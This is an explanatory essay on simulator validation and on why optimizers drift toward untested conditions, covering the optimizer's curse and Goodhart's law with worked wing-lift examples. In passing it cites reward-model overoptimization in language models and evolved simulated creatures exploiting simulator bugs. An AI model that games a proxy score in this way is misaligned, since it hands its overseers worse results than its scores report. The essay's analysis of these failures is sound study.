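# Why optimizers move toward conditions where simulators were never validated

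## What validating a simulator means and what an optimizer does with it

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a design or behaviour would perform in reality, without anyone having to build it or try it out. Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements, which cover only some of the conditions under which someone may later run it. In January 2003, after a piece of foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues report in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that the foam was 400 times larger than the inputs for which Crater's predictions had matched tests.

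Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tile. The engineers discounted the prediction, partly because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small projectiles, and partly because it left out the tile's denser lower layer. They assumed Crater would also overstate the damage from a far larger piece of foam. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, and the inquiry led NASA to issue a formal standard for simulators in 2008.

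In this case, the simulator was used outside its tested range because the foam was so large, and no optimizer was involved. An optimizer is a program that searches for the input with the best simulated result. In one run, it can take a simulator outside its tested range many thousands of times without anyone deciding that it should.

### What a simulator computes, and where it goes wrong

A hand-written simulator starts from equations. For air flowing over a wing, these are the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy, plus formulas for turbulence. The simulator also needs a description of the starting state and the boundaries. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a realistic aircraft, so the program divides space into small cells and time into short steps, computes approximate values for each cell at each step, and adds them up to get a quantity engineers need, such as drag.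 A learned simulator replaces some or all of the equations with a function fitted to recorded data. People can compare the output of either kind of simulator with measurements.

Some errors come from physics that the modeller simplified on purpose, for instance by treating slow-moving air as incompressible. Others come from poorly known numbers, such as the rate of a chemical reaction in a flame or the roughness of a surface. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, list five major sources of error in the computation itself: too coarse a grid, too long a time step, an iterative procedure that stops before it converges, rounding, and programming mistakes.

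The size of these errors depends on what is being simulated. A program that checks for collisions every hundredth of a second will catch an object moving at 1 metre per second when it hits a wall 10 centimetres thick, because the object travels only 1 centimetre between checks. With the same code and time step, an object moving at 100 metres per second travels 1 metre between checks and can pass through the wall without the program detecting a collision.

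For any single measured quantity, Oberkampf and Trucano split the gap between reality and simulation into four parts:

Δ = E1 + E2 + E3 + E4

- E1 is the true value minus the measured value, which is the error of the experiment.
- E2 is the measured value minus the exact solution of the simulator's equations. Simplified physics and badly known parameters belong here.
- E3 is that exact solution minus what the program would compute as its grid and time step shrank to zero.
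- E4 is that limiting result minus what the program computes with the grid, time step, iterations and rounding it really uses.

Since the errors add together, they can also cancel. If simplified physics overstates the lift of a wing by 6% and a coarse grid understates it by the same amount, the simulated lift will match the wind tunnel measurement. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel at another speed. Modellers can produce this kind of agreement deliberately through calibration, which means adjusting uncertain parameters until the output matches the data. Oberkampf and Trucano accept calibration where the modeller has shown the numerical errors to be small. If the modeller instead tunes parameters to compensate for a grid that is too coarse because the computer cannot handle a finer one, they call the result "weakly defensible".

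### Verification and validation

Engineers check a simulator in two ways. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether those equations are the right ones for the intended use. A program can pass verification even if its equations don't describe any real system.

In verification, an engineer compares the simulator's output with known exact answers to test problems. Few realistic problems have such answers, so the engineer also refines the grid and the time step until the result stops changing. In the handbook that accompanies its standard, NASA (2026) cautions that such a result may still be inaccurate, and notes that users commonly accept some leftover numerical error in exchange for a shorter run. That trade is probably more tempting in optimization, where a search may need a hundred thousand runs, than in an ordinary analysis that needs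 ten.

Verification should come before validation. An engineer who reverses the order may blame the physics for a coding mistake, or declare a model valid because two undiscovered errors happen to offset each other.

Validation needs measurements of the real system or of something close to it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". The intended use matters because a flow simulator might predict an airliner's drag in level cruise very well but be useless for the same airliner in a stall, when the air separates from the wing.

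Full tests of complex systems are often impractical, so engineers validate simulators in tiers. The lowest tier consists of unit problems, which are simple, carefully instrumented laboratory experiments that isolate one piece of physics. Benchmark cases combine two or three kinds of physics in specially made hardware, subsystem cases use real components, and the highest tier is the complete system. According to Oberkampf and Trucano, the data get worse toward the highest tier, where experimenters take few measurements, don't record many of the inputs the simulator needs, and usually don't estimate the experimental uncertainty. An optimizer that proposes whole aircraft or robots is working at this tier, where the evidence is weakest.

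### The validated region

Engineers test only particular cases, however many tiers they test. Oberkampf and Trucano argue that one can validate individual results of a program but never the program itself. For complex physics, they consider it indefensible to call a whole program "validated" because it matched data well, though this is common practice.

The engineers can reasonably claim to have validated the simulator within a region of inputs. NASA calls this the domain of validation and defines it as the region enclosing all sets of inputs for which the simulator's responses compare favourably with the reference data. Whether they compare favourably depends on a tolerance that somebody chose for some purpose, so a purpose that requires a tighter tolerance shrinks the region. The region encloses the tested cases, so nobody measured most of the points inside it.

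Even inside the validated region, fidelity, the closeness of a simulator's predictions to reality, can therefore refer to either the average error or the worst error. A set of test comparisons gives a fair estimate of the average error over conditions like those tested, but it doesn't bound the worst error, which may occur between the tested points. The average is often good enough for predicting how an ordinary design will behave.

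Outside the validated region, engineers can only infer how accurate the simulator is, and the strength of that inference varies a great deal. Oberkampf and Trucano give the example of a smooth, single-fluid flow between fixed walls, which is very well understood. Once the geometry is fixed, the flow depends only on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. Even so, a small change in that number can turn a steady flow into an unsteady one, or a two-dimensional flow into a three-dimensional one. For more complex processes, they knew of no general method for deciding how close a new case is to the validated ones.

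The simulator usually gives no sign that this has happened. NASA distinguishes the domain of validation from the limits of the model, which are the broadest bounds within which the program still produces results. In the zone between the two, the program runs normally and returns a number that nobody has checked. NASA permits work in this zone, but users who go outside the simulator's permissible uses or its domains of verification and validation must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what likely consequences.

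This rule is sensible for an engineer who runs a few dozen cases and looks at each one, but it fits an automated search less well. If the warning appears only in the final report, the search has already used unchecked scores to decide which designs to keep. Software could instead apply the rule to every run, and the handbook does advise developers to build in automatic checks, such as one for inputs outside the range of a lookup table. But that check only catches inputs beyond the program's limits, and the validated region is normally smaller.

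### Why typical conditions get validated

Simulators tend to be validated around ordinary operation, even though NASA asks engineers to consider emergency, abnormal and off-design conditions, unexpected inputs and human error when they choose test cases. NASA also acknowledges in its handbook that good agreement over the widest range of conditions is "not always possible or affordable".

One obstacle is that measurements need hardware. Oberkampf and Trucano point out that test data from complete systems and subsystems always come from equipment that already exists, mainly through large test programmes. The people who run those programmes want to know whether the product works and is safe. They have a fixed schedule and a tight budget, and they rarely record everything a simulator would need as input. A radically new design has no test data at all because nobody has built it.

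Extreme tests also cost more and cause more damage. Some need conditions that no facility can produce, and others would endanger the public or the environment or breach a treaty. Oberkampf and Trucano mention the failure of a full-scale nuclear containment building and a fire spreading through a high-rise as events that engineers must simulate because they cannot stage them.

Validating a simulator against data from past designs works well enough for much everyday engineering because people propose designs that resemble the old ones. A manufacturer who slightly changes last year's pump stays close to last year's data, where the simulator is reliable.

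### The search loop

An optimizer doesn't do this unless someone programs it to. It repeatedly proposes candidates, simulates them, scores the results, and uses the best ones to decide what to propose next. A candidate may be a shape, a list of parameter settings, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing an agent's action from what the agent observes.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and creates each new generation by altering or recombining copies of those that scored best. Gradient-based design calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the simulated score, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that raises the score. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts inside the simulator and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

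All three methods can be described with the same notation. For a candidate x, let S(x) be the simulated score, T(x) the true performance that x would achieve in reality, and e(x) the model error. Then

S(x) = T(x) + e(x)

Higher scores are better, so a positive e(x) means that the simulator is too optimistic about x. (Oberkampf and Trucano subtract simulation from reality, so their Δ has the opposite sign.) The loop uses only S. Validation estimates e, with some measurement error, for the few candidates that somebody built and tested.

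Suppose design A has a true performance of 78 and a model error of +2, so it scores 80, while design B has a true performance of 60 and a model error of +35, so it scores 95. The optimizer selects B, even though B is 18 points worse in reality, because B's model error is 33 points higher. B is an exploit, meaning a candidate whose high simulated score comes mainly from model error. If the simulator had overrated both designs by 35 points, A would have scored 113 to B's 95, and the optimizer would have chosen correctly. Even a large error therefore misleads a search only if it differs between candidates and favours the wrong ones. When it does, the outcome is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people select for it.

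Each candidate also determines its own operating conditions. A wing's shape determines the pressures on it, and a walking policy determines how fast the robot's legs move and how hard its feet strike the ground. The choice of x therefore determines whether the simulator is working inside its validated region, even when the engineer never listed speed or pressure as a variable to optimize.

The last quantity is optimization strength, which is how strongly the search selects for high scores. Calculations usually represent it by n, the number of candidates drawn independently before the one with the highest S is kept. With n = 1 there is no selection, and the average error found in validation is a fair guide as long as the candidate resembles the tested ones. The candidate kept when n = 1,000,000 has the highest of a million scores. Real optimizers build each round of candidates on the previous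 one, so their draws are not independent and n only roughly measures how much selection they apply.

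## How search leaves the validated region

A simulator can be accurate for nearly every candidate and still lead an optimizer to a bad one. Suppose a million candidates have true performance between 0 and 100. The simulator scores all but one of them exactly, and it gives that one a 200 when its true performance is 10. The average error is 0.00019 points, which would look excellent in a validation study, but any search that reaches the overrated candidate will return it.

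The mathematician Terence Tao observed in an online comment about Goodhart's law that argmax, the operation that finds where a function is highest, can be very unstable. An approximation may match the original function well in typical cases and still peak somewhere else because the two differ in a few unusual cases. He also warned against inferring a function's best or worst behaviour from its average behaviour.

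In engineering, the unusual cases Tao mentions often lie outside the validated region, for three separate reasons. First, the objective may keep improving toward the region's edge. Second, a design with many variables has far more combinations than anyone can test. Third, selection favours candidates that the simulator overrates, and these are more common where nobody has calibrated it.

### An objective that points outward

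Engineers usually optimize quantities like speed, lift or range, which tend to rise as some design variable increases. If the simulated score rises with a variable throughout the validated region, the search ends at the region's edge or beyond it, because increasing the variable slightly from any point inside raises the score. This would happen even if the simulator made no errors within the region.

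A wing is a simple example. Its angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Its lift coefficient is its lift divided by its area and by the pressure of the moving air, which lets engineers compare wings of different sizes at different speeds. Thin-airfoil theory, a classical simplification that ignores the air's friction, gives a symmetrical wing the lift coefficient

C = 2π × angle of attack in radians

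This comes to 0.55 at 5 degrees and 4.93 at 45 degrees. According to NASA's educational page *Angle of Attack*, lift is proportional to the angle only within about 10 degrees of zero. At steeper angles the wing can stall and abruptly lose lift. The stall angle is very hard to predict mathematically, so engineers usually find it in a wind tunnel. They tend to leave the lift curve blank beyond that angle because the flow there is unsteady and hard to measure.

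Some measurements from beyond the stall exist because of the Darrieus wind turbine, whose blades circle a vertical axis and meet the air at angles that can exceed 25 degrees in normal operation. Most published wing data didn't cover such angles. *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Seven Symmetrical Airfoil Sections Through 180-Degree Angle of Attack* (Sheldahl and Klimas, 1981) gives lift and drag tables for the whole range. The comparison below uses its figures for the NACA 0012, a popular symmetrical wing section, at a Reynolds number of 700,000.

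| Angle of attack | Lift coefficient from the formula | Lift coefficient in the tables | Model error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 10° | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| 11° | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| 16° | 1.75 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| 45° | 4.93 | 1.09 | 3.85 |
| 90° | 9.87 | 0.07 | 9.80 |

Sheldahl and Klimas calculated the values for small angles and early stall with a computer program, so the agreement at 5 degrees is between two calculations. The values at 45 and 90 degrees come from wind tunnel tests at Wichita State University.

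Suppose an optimizer uses the formula as its simulator and can choose any angle from 0 to 45 degrees. The predicted lift coefficient rises by 0.11 per degree, so the search ends at 45 degrees, where the formula predicts 4.93. The real wing would reach 1.09, so the formula overstates its lift by a factor of about 4.5.

The optimizer first moves toward steeper angles because a steeper wing really does produce more lift, and the formula is nearly right up to about 10 degrees. But the formula predicts that lift keeps rising even after the real wing has stalled.

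The harm depends on where the engineer happened to set the upper limit. At 45 degrees the wing has about as much lift as at 11 degrees, just before the stall, but about 60 times the drag (a coefficient of 1.075 instead of 0.0175). With a limit of 16 degrees, the wing would have had less than half of its peak lift. With a limit of 90 degrees, it would have been broadside to the wind with almost no lift, while the simulator would have predicted a lift coefficient of 9.87. The simulated score rises steadily through all of these angles, so an engineer can't tell from it which outcome to expect.

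The best designs are sometimes outside the validated region, because true performance can keep rising past its edge. A company that has refined the same kind of product for decades has probably found most of the good designs near its existing data, so a search for something much better has to go further out. But the simulator's score can rise in the same way whether the design is really better or a formula has stopped applying.

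### Combinations that nobody tested

An optimizer can also leave the validated region while keeping every variable within its tested range. In the wind tunnel programme behind the turbine tables, small models covered angles up to 180 degrees, but only at Reynolds numbers up to about 0.70 million. (The Reynolds number rises with a wing's size and speed.) A larger model reached 1.76 million but was too large to test beyond 30 degrees. A wing at 45 degrees and a Reynolds number of 1.5 million is within the tested range of both variables, but no test came close to that combination.

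Sheldahl and Klimas filled the gap by assuming that the Reynolds number hardly affects lift well past the stall. This was reasonable because they had seen little effect beyond 25 degrees in the range they could test. The same assumption would be badly wrong near the stall. At 12 degrees, their tables give a lift coefficient of 0.48 at a Reynolds number of 360,000 and 1.12 at 1 million, because the wing stalls earlier at the lower Reynolds number. At 5 degrees, the coefficient is 0.55 at both, so an engineer who studied only that angle would conclude that the Reynolds number has no effect on lift.

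Near the stall, a wing's lift at a given angle can also depend on whether the angle is increasing or decreasing. The researchers measured this effect up to about 30 degrees, but they took all the data for the full range with the angle increasing.

If each variable has three settings, testing every combination takes 9 tests for two variables, 59,049 for ten, and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Engineers therefore often start from a baseline design and change one or a few variables at a time.

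Tests that change one variable at a time cover little of the design space when there are many variables. If each variable is scaled so that its tested range runs from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0, these tests reach a distance of at most 1 from the baseline. A generous assumption is that they establish the simulator's accuracy for every combination within that distance. With two variables, those combinations form a disc that fills 79% of the square of allowed designs. With ten variables, they fill 0.25% of the allowed space, and with twenty, about one part in 40 million. With that many variables, even a candidate chosen at random is almost certain to lie outside the region covered by the tests.

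Selection can take the search even further. If the score rises or falls steadily with each variable, the simulated optimum is at a corner of the allowed space, where every variable is at one of its limits. With 25 variables, a corner is five times as far from the baseline as a test that moves only one variable to its limit.

A simulator can still be accurate at an untested combination of variables. If each variable contributed its own error regardless of the others, an engineer could measure the errors by testing one variable at a time, then add them up for any combination. The danger comes from interactions like the one between angle and Reynolds number, which one-at-a-time tests can't detect. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of variables.

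### Selection for optimistic errors

The remaining cause is the simulator's errors. Selection causes trouble even when the simulator is equally reliable everywhere, so that case comes first.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. In the simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

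Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write S for the simulated score and T for the true performance, as before. Let c be the candidate with the highest simulated score and b the one with the highest true performance. Then

S(c) − T(c) ≥ S(c) − T(b) ≥ S(b) − T(b)

The first inequality holds because T(b) is at least as large as T(c), and the second because S(c) is at least as large as S(b). Since b does not depend on the simulator's errors, the last term averages zero. The chosen candidate's error therefore averages zero or more.

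Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. If the three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and if they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed an error in the original simulation that had put the 0.54 figure at 0.22.

Errors that all options share also do less harm. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time, and the disappointment averages zero.

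Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a closely related bias in robot training. Nobody knows the exact friction or masses of a real robot, so they treat these parameters as random. Let J(x) be the score of policy x averaged over all possible parameter values. An engineer can't compute J exactly, so the engineer samples m simulators with different parameters and computes the policy's average score across them, Ĵ(x). For any fixed policy, Ĵ(x) is unbiased, so its expected value is J(x). The simulation optimization bias is

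b = E[max Ĵ(x)] − max J(x)

where E denotes the average over all the samples of simulators that the engineer might have drawn, and each maximum covers all policies.

Muratore and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that b is never negative. The inequality applies because taking a maximum is a convex operation, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The result also follows without the theorem, because in any sample the highest value of Ĵ is at least Ĵ(x) for any policy x. Averaging both sides over all samples gives E[max Ĵ] ≥ J(x) for every policy, including the one with the highest J.

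Suppose a robot's floor is equally likely to be rough or slippery. Policy A scores 10 on a rough floor and 0 on a slippery one, and policy B does the reverse, so both average 5. An engineer who samples one simulator will always find a policy that scores 10, so the bias is 5. With two sampled simulators, the floors match half the time and the best policy scores 10. The other half of the time, the floors differ and both policies average 5. The best simulated score therefore averages 7.5, so the bias is 2.5. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, adding simulators never increases the bias.

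They also tested policies on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator, with parameter values from the manufacturer, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. These failures fit the theory but don't measure the bias, because a wrong value for friction or motor delay could also make a policy fail, even if selection hadn't inflated its simulated score.

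The optimizer's curse and the simulation optimization bias both produce overoptimistic scores, even when errors are unbiased and equally large everywhere, but neither explains why a search would move to extremes. Suppose 10,000 candidates lie inside the validated region and 100 lie outside, all equally good in reality, and the errors have the same spread in both groups. The winner then comes from outside about 1% of the time, which is that group's share of the total. The winner's score will be too high, but the search has no tendency to leave the region.

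### Why errors spread more widely outside

That tendency appears when errors vary more outside the validated region than inside it, and calibration tends to cause this. Suppose one engineer models drag as proportional to speed and another as proportional to speed squared, and both fit their formulas to a measured drag of 100 newtons at 10 metres per second. At 11 metres per second, the formulas give 110 and 121 newtons. At 50 metres per second, they give 500 and 2,500. Calibration makes the formulas agree at the tested speed but does little to constrain them far from it. Engineers also fix the bugs that tests expose, which removes errors mostly in tested conditions.

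Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a small example of selection among options whose estimates differ in accuracy. Five actions are truly worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will probably choose a bad one. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability is about 90%.

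The same arithmetic applies when an optimizer chooses between tested and untested candidates. Suppose there are 10,000 tested candidates whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 untested ones whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. All have a true performance of 0, and the errors are normal, independent and unbiased. The largest error averages about 0.39 among the tested candidates and about 2.5 among the untested ones, so the highest-scoring candidate is practically always untested, even though the tested ones outnumber the untested a hundred to one.

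In this version, the search leaves the validated region but doesn't end up with a worse candidate. If every untested candidate is instead truly 3 points worse, its simulated score averages −3. An untested candidate then wins only if its error exceeds 3 by enough to beat the best tested score. With 10,000 tested and 100 untested candidates, this happens about 3.5% of the time. The next table shows what happens when the search uses the same simulator but considers a hundredth as many or a hundred times as many candidates of each kind.

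| Tested candidates | Untested candidates | How often an untested one wins | Winner's average simulated score | Winner's average true performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.5% | 0.39 | −0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 0.86 | −2.7 |

Only the number of draws changes between rows; the share of untested candidates stays at about 1%, and the typical error stays the same. From the second row to the third, the largest error rises by about 0.1 among the tested candidates and by about 1.3 among the untested ones, because the untested candidates' errors have ten times the spread. The best untested score therefore overtakes the best tested one. An engineer who watched only the simulated score would see it rise from 0.39 to 0.86 and think the larger search had helped, even though the chosen designs went from nearly harmless to almost 3 points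 worse.

In a real simulator, two wings of nearly the same shape will have nearly the same model error, so a million similar candidates amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. The simulator might also have a broad area of optimistic error outside the validated region. A gradient-based search that reaches such an area can follow the rising score, and may need far fewer candidates than these calculations suggest. The table shows the direction of the effect, but doesn't predict how quickly any particular optimizer will run into it.

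If someone knew how unreliable each score was, they could correct for it. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a judgement made beforehand about how good such options usually are. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the combined figure stays to the prior. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the assumed error sizes are right. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities would come from, which is especially hard to answer outside the validated region, where nobody has measured the errors. According to Arbital, a wide search would also tend to find the candidates whose uncertainty someone had underestimated.

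### When the search stays inside

Optimizers sometimes stay inside the validated region because the simulator is pessimistic about conditions outside it. For example, if a program greatly overstates drag at high speeds, a search for low drag will avoid high speeds. Engineers often prefer errors in this direction because the resulting designs are safe. However, the search may miss good designs, and nobody will notice because nobody builds them.

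To keep a strong search inside the validated region, the simulator has to be pessimistic about nearly every untested candidate, not just on average. Suppose the untested candidates in the last calculation are as good as the tested ones, but the simulator underrates them by 3 points on average, with the same spread of 1. Their simulated scores are then the same as before, so one of them still wins about 91% of the time in the largest search. The search leaves the region just as often, but it does less harm because the winner is no worse than the tested candidates.

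The search can also stay inside the validated region because the best design is there. An engineer might maximize the wing's ratio of lift to drag instead of its lift. In Sheldahl and Klimas's tables, this ratio peaks at about 69 at 8 degrees, well before the stall. If the simulator takes its drag from the tables but its lift from the thin-airfoil formula, which is still wrong by 3.85 at 45 degrees, its highest simulated ratio is at 10 degrees. The true ratio there is 65, so the engineer loses about 5%. The steep rise in drag at the stall outweighs the formula's error in lift. This works only because the simulator's drag is right. If it missed the stall in both lift and drag, the search could move outward again.

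Arbital states a more general version of this condition: the best candidates' advantage must be larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. It also describes a case, credited to Scott Garrabrant, in which the score and the true performance are jointly normal and positively correlated. Picking the highest score is then still the best way to get high true performance, even though the result will usually fall short of the prediction. The two-group calculation doesn't follow this pattern because the spread of the errors differs between the groups.

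A weak search may never find a simulator's exploits. In the smallest search in the table, with 101 candidates, an untested one won only 0.06% of the time. An engineer who starts a gradient-based search from a proven design and stops after a few steps may also miss the exploits, because every candidate is close to the starting point. The same can happen when a search gets stuck at a nearby local optimum, a point that scores higher than its immediate neighbours but not the highest overall. A simulator may therefore give good results for years and then fail when someone buys a faster computer or a better optimizer.

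Finally, the engineer can set tight bounds. The objective still favors larger angles, but if the optimizer of the wing's lift can't go past 10 degrees, it will stop there, where the formula is off by only 0.06. To choose the bounds, the engineer has to know where the simulator stops being reliable. This was easy for the wing because there was one variable and a well-known stall.

Separate limits on each of twenty variables still allow nearly all of the untested combinations. Limits on a design's shape may also not limit the operating conditions the shape creates. A bound tight enough to keep every candidate near the test data also excludes any better design further away.

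## How this relates to extremal Goodhart

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control something. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes less reliable when someone selects for it. When an engineer validates a simulator, the pattern is that simulated scores agree with measurements, and an optimizer then selects for those scores.

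Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in an online post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then added simple mathematical models in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, where they call the measure a proxy for the goal.

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into conditions where the relationship that people observed no longer holds.
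- **Causal:** someone's own action breaks the link, as when a company builds so many windmills that they slow the wind it had measured.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals takes advantage of the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The simulated score is a proxy for true performance, and a search that leaves the validated region is usually a case of extremal Goodhart. Other Goodhart mechanisms, such as causal Goodhart, can also occur. Suppose manufacturers have always given heavy cars better brakes, and a simulator learned from their records predicts that heavier cars stop sooner. A search that adds weight without changing the brakes will fail even at ordinary weights, because the better brakes caused the shorter stops.

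### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In model insufficiency, someone has simplified a relationship in a way that works well enough under the observed conditions. With M for the proxy, G for the goal and s for the state of the system, their model is

M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here G′ is an error that depends on the state, like e(x) in the earlier equation S(x) = T(x) + e(x). The error is small where people made their observations and grows elsewhere, even though the true relationship is the same in both places.

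A simulator that moves forward in time steps can fail in this way. The simplest scheme, the Euler method, assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. For a limb that swings back and forth without friction, each step multiplies the limb's energy by

1 + (2π × cycles per second × step length)²

The true energy stays constant. With a time step of one millisecond, a limb that completes one cycle every two seconds gains about 1% in energy per second, which an engineer might never notice. A limb that completes ten cycles per second ends each second with 51 times the energy it started with. Search has found this error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes simulated swimmers that gained speed by twitching small body parts.

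In a change of regime, the observed relationship may be exactly right up to some threshold a, beyond which a different one applies:

G = M + x when M ≤ a
G = M + y when M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, the thin-airfoil formula stops applying once a wing passes its stall angle.

Their model is simpler than most real cases because x and y are constants. Suppose a is 100, x is 0 and y is −30. A candidate that scores 100 is truly worth 100, and one that scores 101 is worth only 71. But one that scores 140 is worth 110, so a strong enough search would make up the loss. For the wing, the gap between score and true worth keeps widening after the stall.

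Whether a failure counts as one form or the other depends partly on the simulator. The same physical laws govern air before and after a stall. The stall looks like a change of regime because the thin-airfoil formula leaves out friction, which matters little at small angles but a great deal at large ones. In practice, the two forms have different remedies. Making the time step a hundred times shorter would cut the fast limb's energy gain to about 4% per second, but more computation would not make the formula predict a stall.

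### When further selection makes things worse

In regressional Goodhart, the chosen candidate is usually good, just not as good as its score. Suppose true performance and model error are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned scoring model, derives a formula that in this case becomes

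expected T = average T + (S − average T) × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If true performance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the last fraction is 0.8. A candidate that scores 80 is then worth 74 on average, and one that scores 90 is worth 82. Both fall short of their scores, but the engineer should still choose the higher one.

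Under these assumptions, true performance can't fall on average as the score rises. If it does fall, either the noise has a different distribution or something else is causing the decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that independent errors alone can make the highest scores misleading if very large errors are common enough.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that the regressional case isn't really Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone selected for it and is no worse a guide at the top of the range. The objection to the name is fair, but selection can still leave an engineer delivering a performance of 74 after promising a customer 80.

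The earlier calculation with tested and untested candidates combines the two mechanisms. Its errors are pure noise, but a stronger search selects its winner from the group with more noise, and true performance falls.

Garrabrant's post also describes a case in which true performance falls because of a limit on what is possible. Suppose score (S) and true performance (T) are positively correlated, both are measured relative to the average candidate, and physical limits rule out every candidate for which S² + T² exceeds 100. A moderately strong search finds candidates that do well on both. At a score of 8, true performance can still be as high as 6, but at the highest possible score of 10, it must be 0. An unlimited search for the highest score therefore finds a candidate whose true performance is only average.

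### Why more ordinary data may not help

More measurements under ordinary conditions reduce regressional Goodhart because the chosen candidate also operates under those conditions. If the simulator has random inputs, averaging more runs shrinks the noise. If it always gives the same answer for the same input, more comparisons with reality let the engineer calibrate it better. In the example above, halving the standard deviation of the errors to 2.5 raises the expected true worth of a candidate that scores 80 from 74 to about 78.

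They do much less about extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the case of someone who fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. Suppose engineers have tested a machine at settings from 0 to 10, and their simulator predicts that performance equals the setting v. Two possible truths fit the tests almost equally well:

T = v − 0.001v²
T = v − 0.0001v³

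At a setting of 10, both give 9.9, so the simulator is off by only 1%. But the first peaks at a setting of 500, with a performance of 250, and the second peaks at about 58, with a performance of about 38. If the second is true and the engineers choose 500, the performance is −12,000.

Ordinary data can distinguish the two in principle. At a setting of 5, they differ by 0.0125. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the engineers would need about 6,400 measurements there for the difference to be twice the standard error of the average. At a setting of 50, the two differ by 10, so one measurement would be enough. When the problem comes from a change of regime, ordinary data may contain no trace of it.

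In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the two mechanisms to interpolation (estimating values between known points) and extrapolation (estimating values beyond them). They consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the proxy may look fine under weak optimization and then fail with little or no warning as optimization gets stronger.

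The comparison works best with few variables. With twenty, nearly all prediction involves some extrapolation, and the size of the error depends on how far the candidate is from the tested conditions and how quickly the error grows in that direction.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that a correction based on a prior, like the one Smith and Winkler propose, would solve the extremal problem in principle. But the prior has to include the truth among its possibilities. An engineer might allow for many slopes in the line that relates lift to angle and still leave out the stall. The correction would then be confidently wrong at 45 degrees.

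### Three meanings of "extreme"

Manheim and Garrabrant define extremal Goodhart by an extreme value of the proxy, which for a simulator means an extreme score. Engineers more often mean an extreme input, such as a very high speed or a steep angle. "Extreme" can also describe conditions that are merely rare in the validation data. All three meanings apply when the lift formula leads a search to 45 degrees, but they don't always occur together.

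| Case | Extreme score | Extreme input | Rare in the validation data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift formula checked up to 10°, search ends at 45° | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tables of measured lift, wing at 90° | No | Yes | No |
| Collision fault throws a creature into the air | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collision fault gives a walking robot a small push | No | No | Yes |

A wing at 90 degrees is in an extreme position, but the tables are reliable there because people measured wings at that angle. In the last row, the robot's limbs are at ordinary angles and move at ordinary speeds, and its simulated walking speed is plausible. The only unusual thing is that two corners of its body touch in a way that no test covered.

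The rarity of the conditions best explains the failures. Garrabrant notes that ordinary observations may include very few cases with an extremely high proxy value, so those cases can all be bad without much effect on the overall correlation. The same is true of any rare set of conditions, whatever its proxy values.

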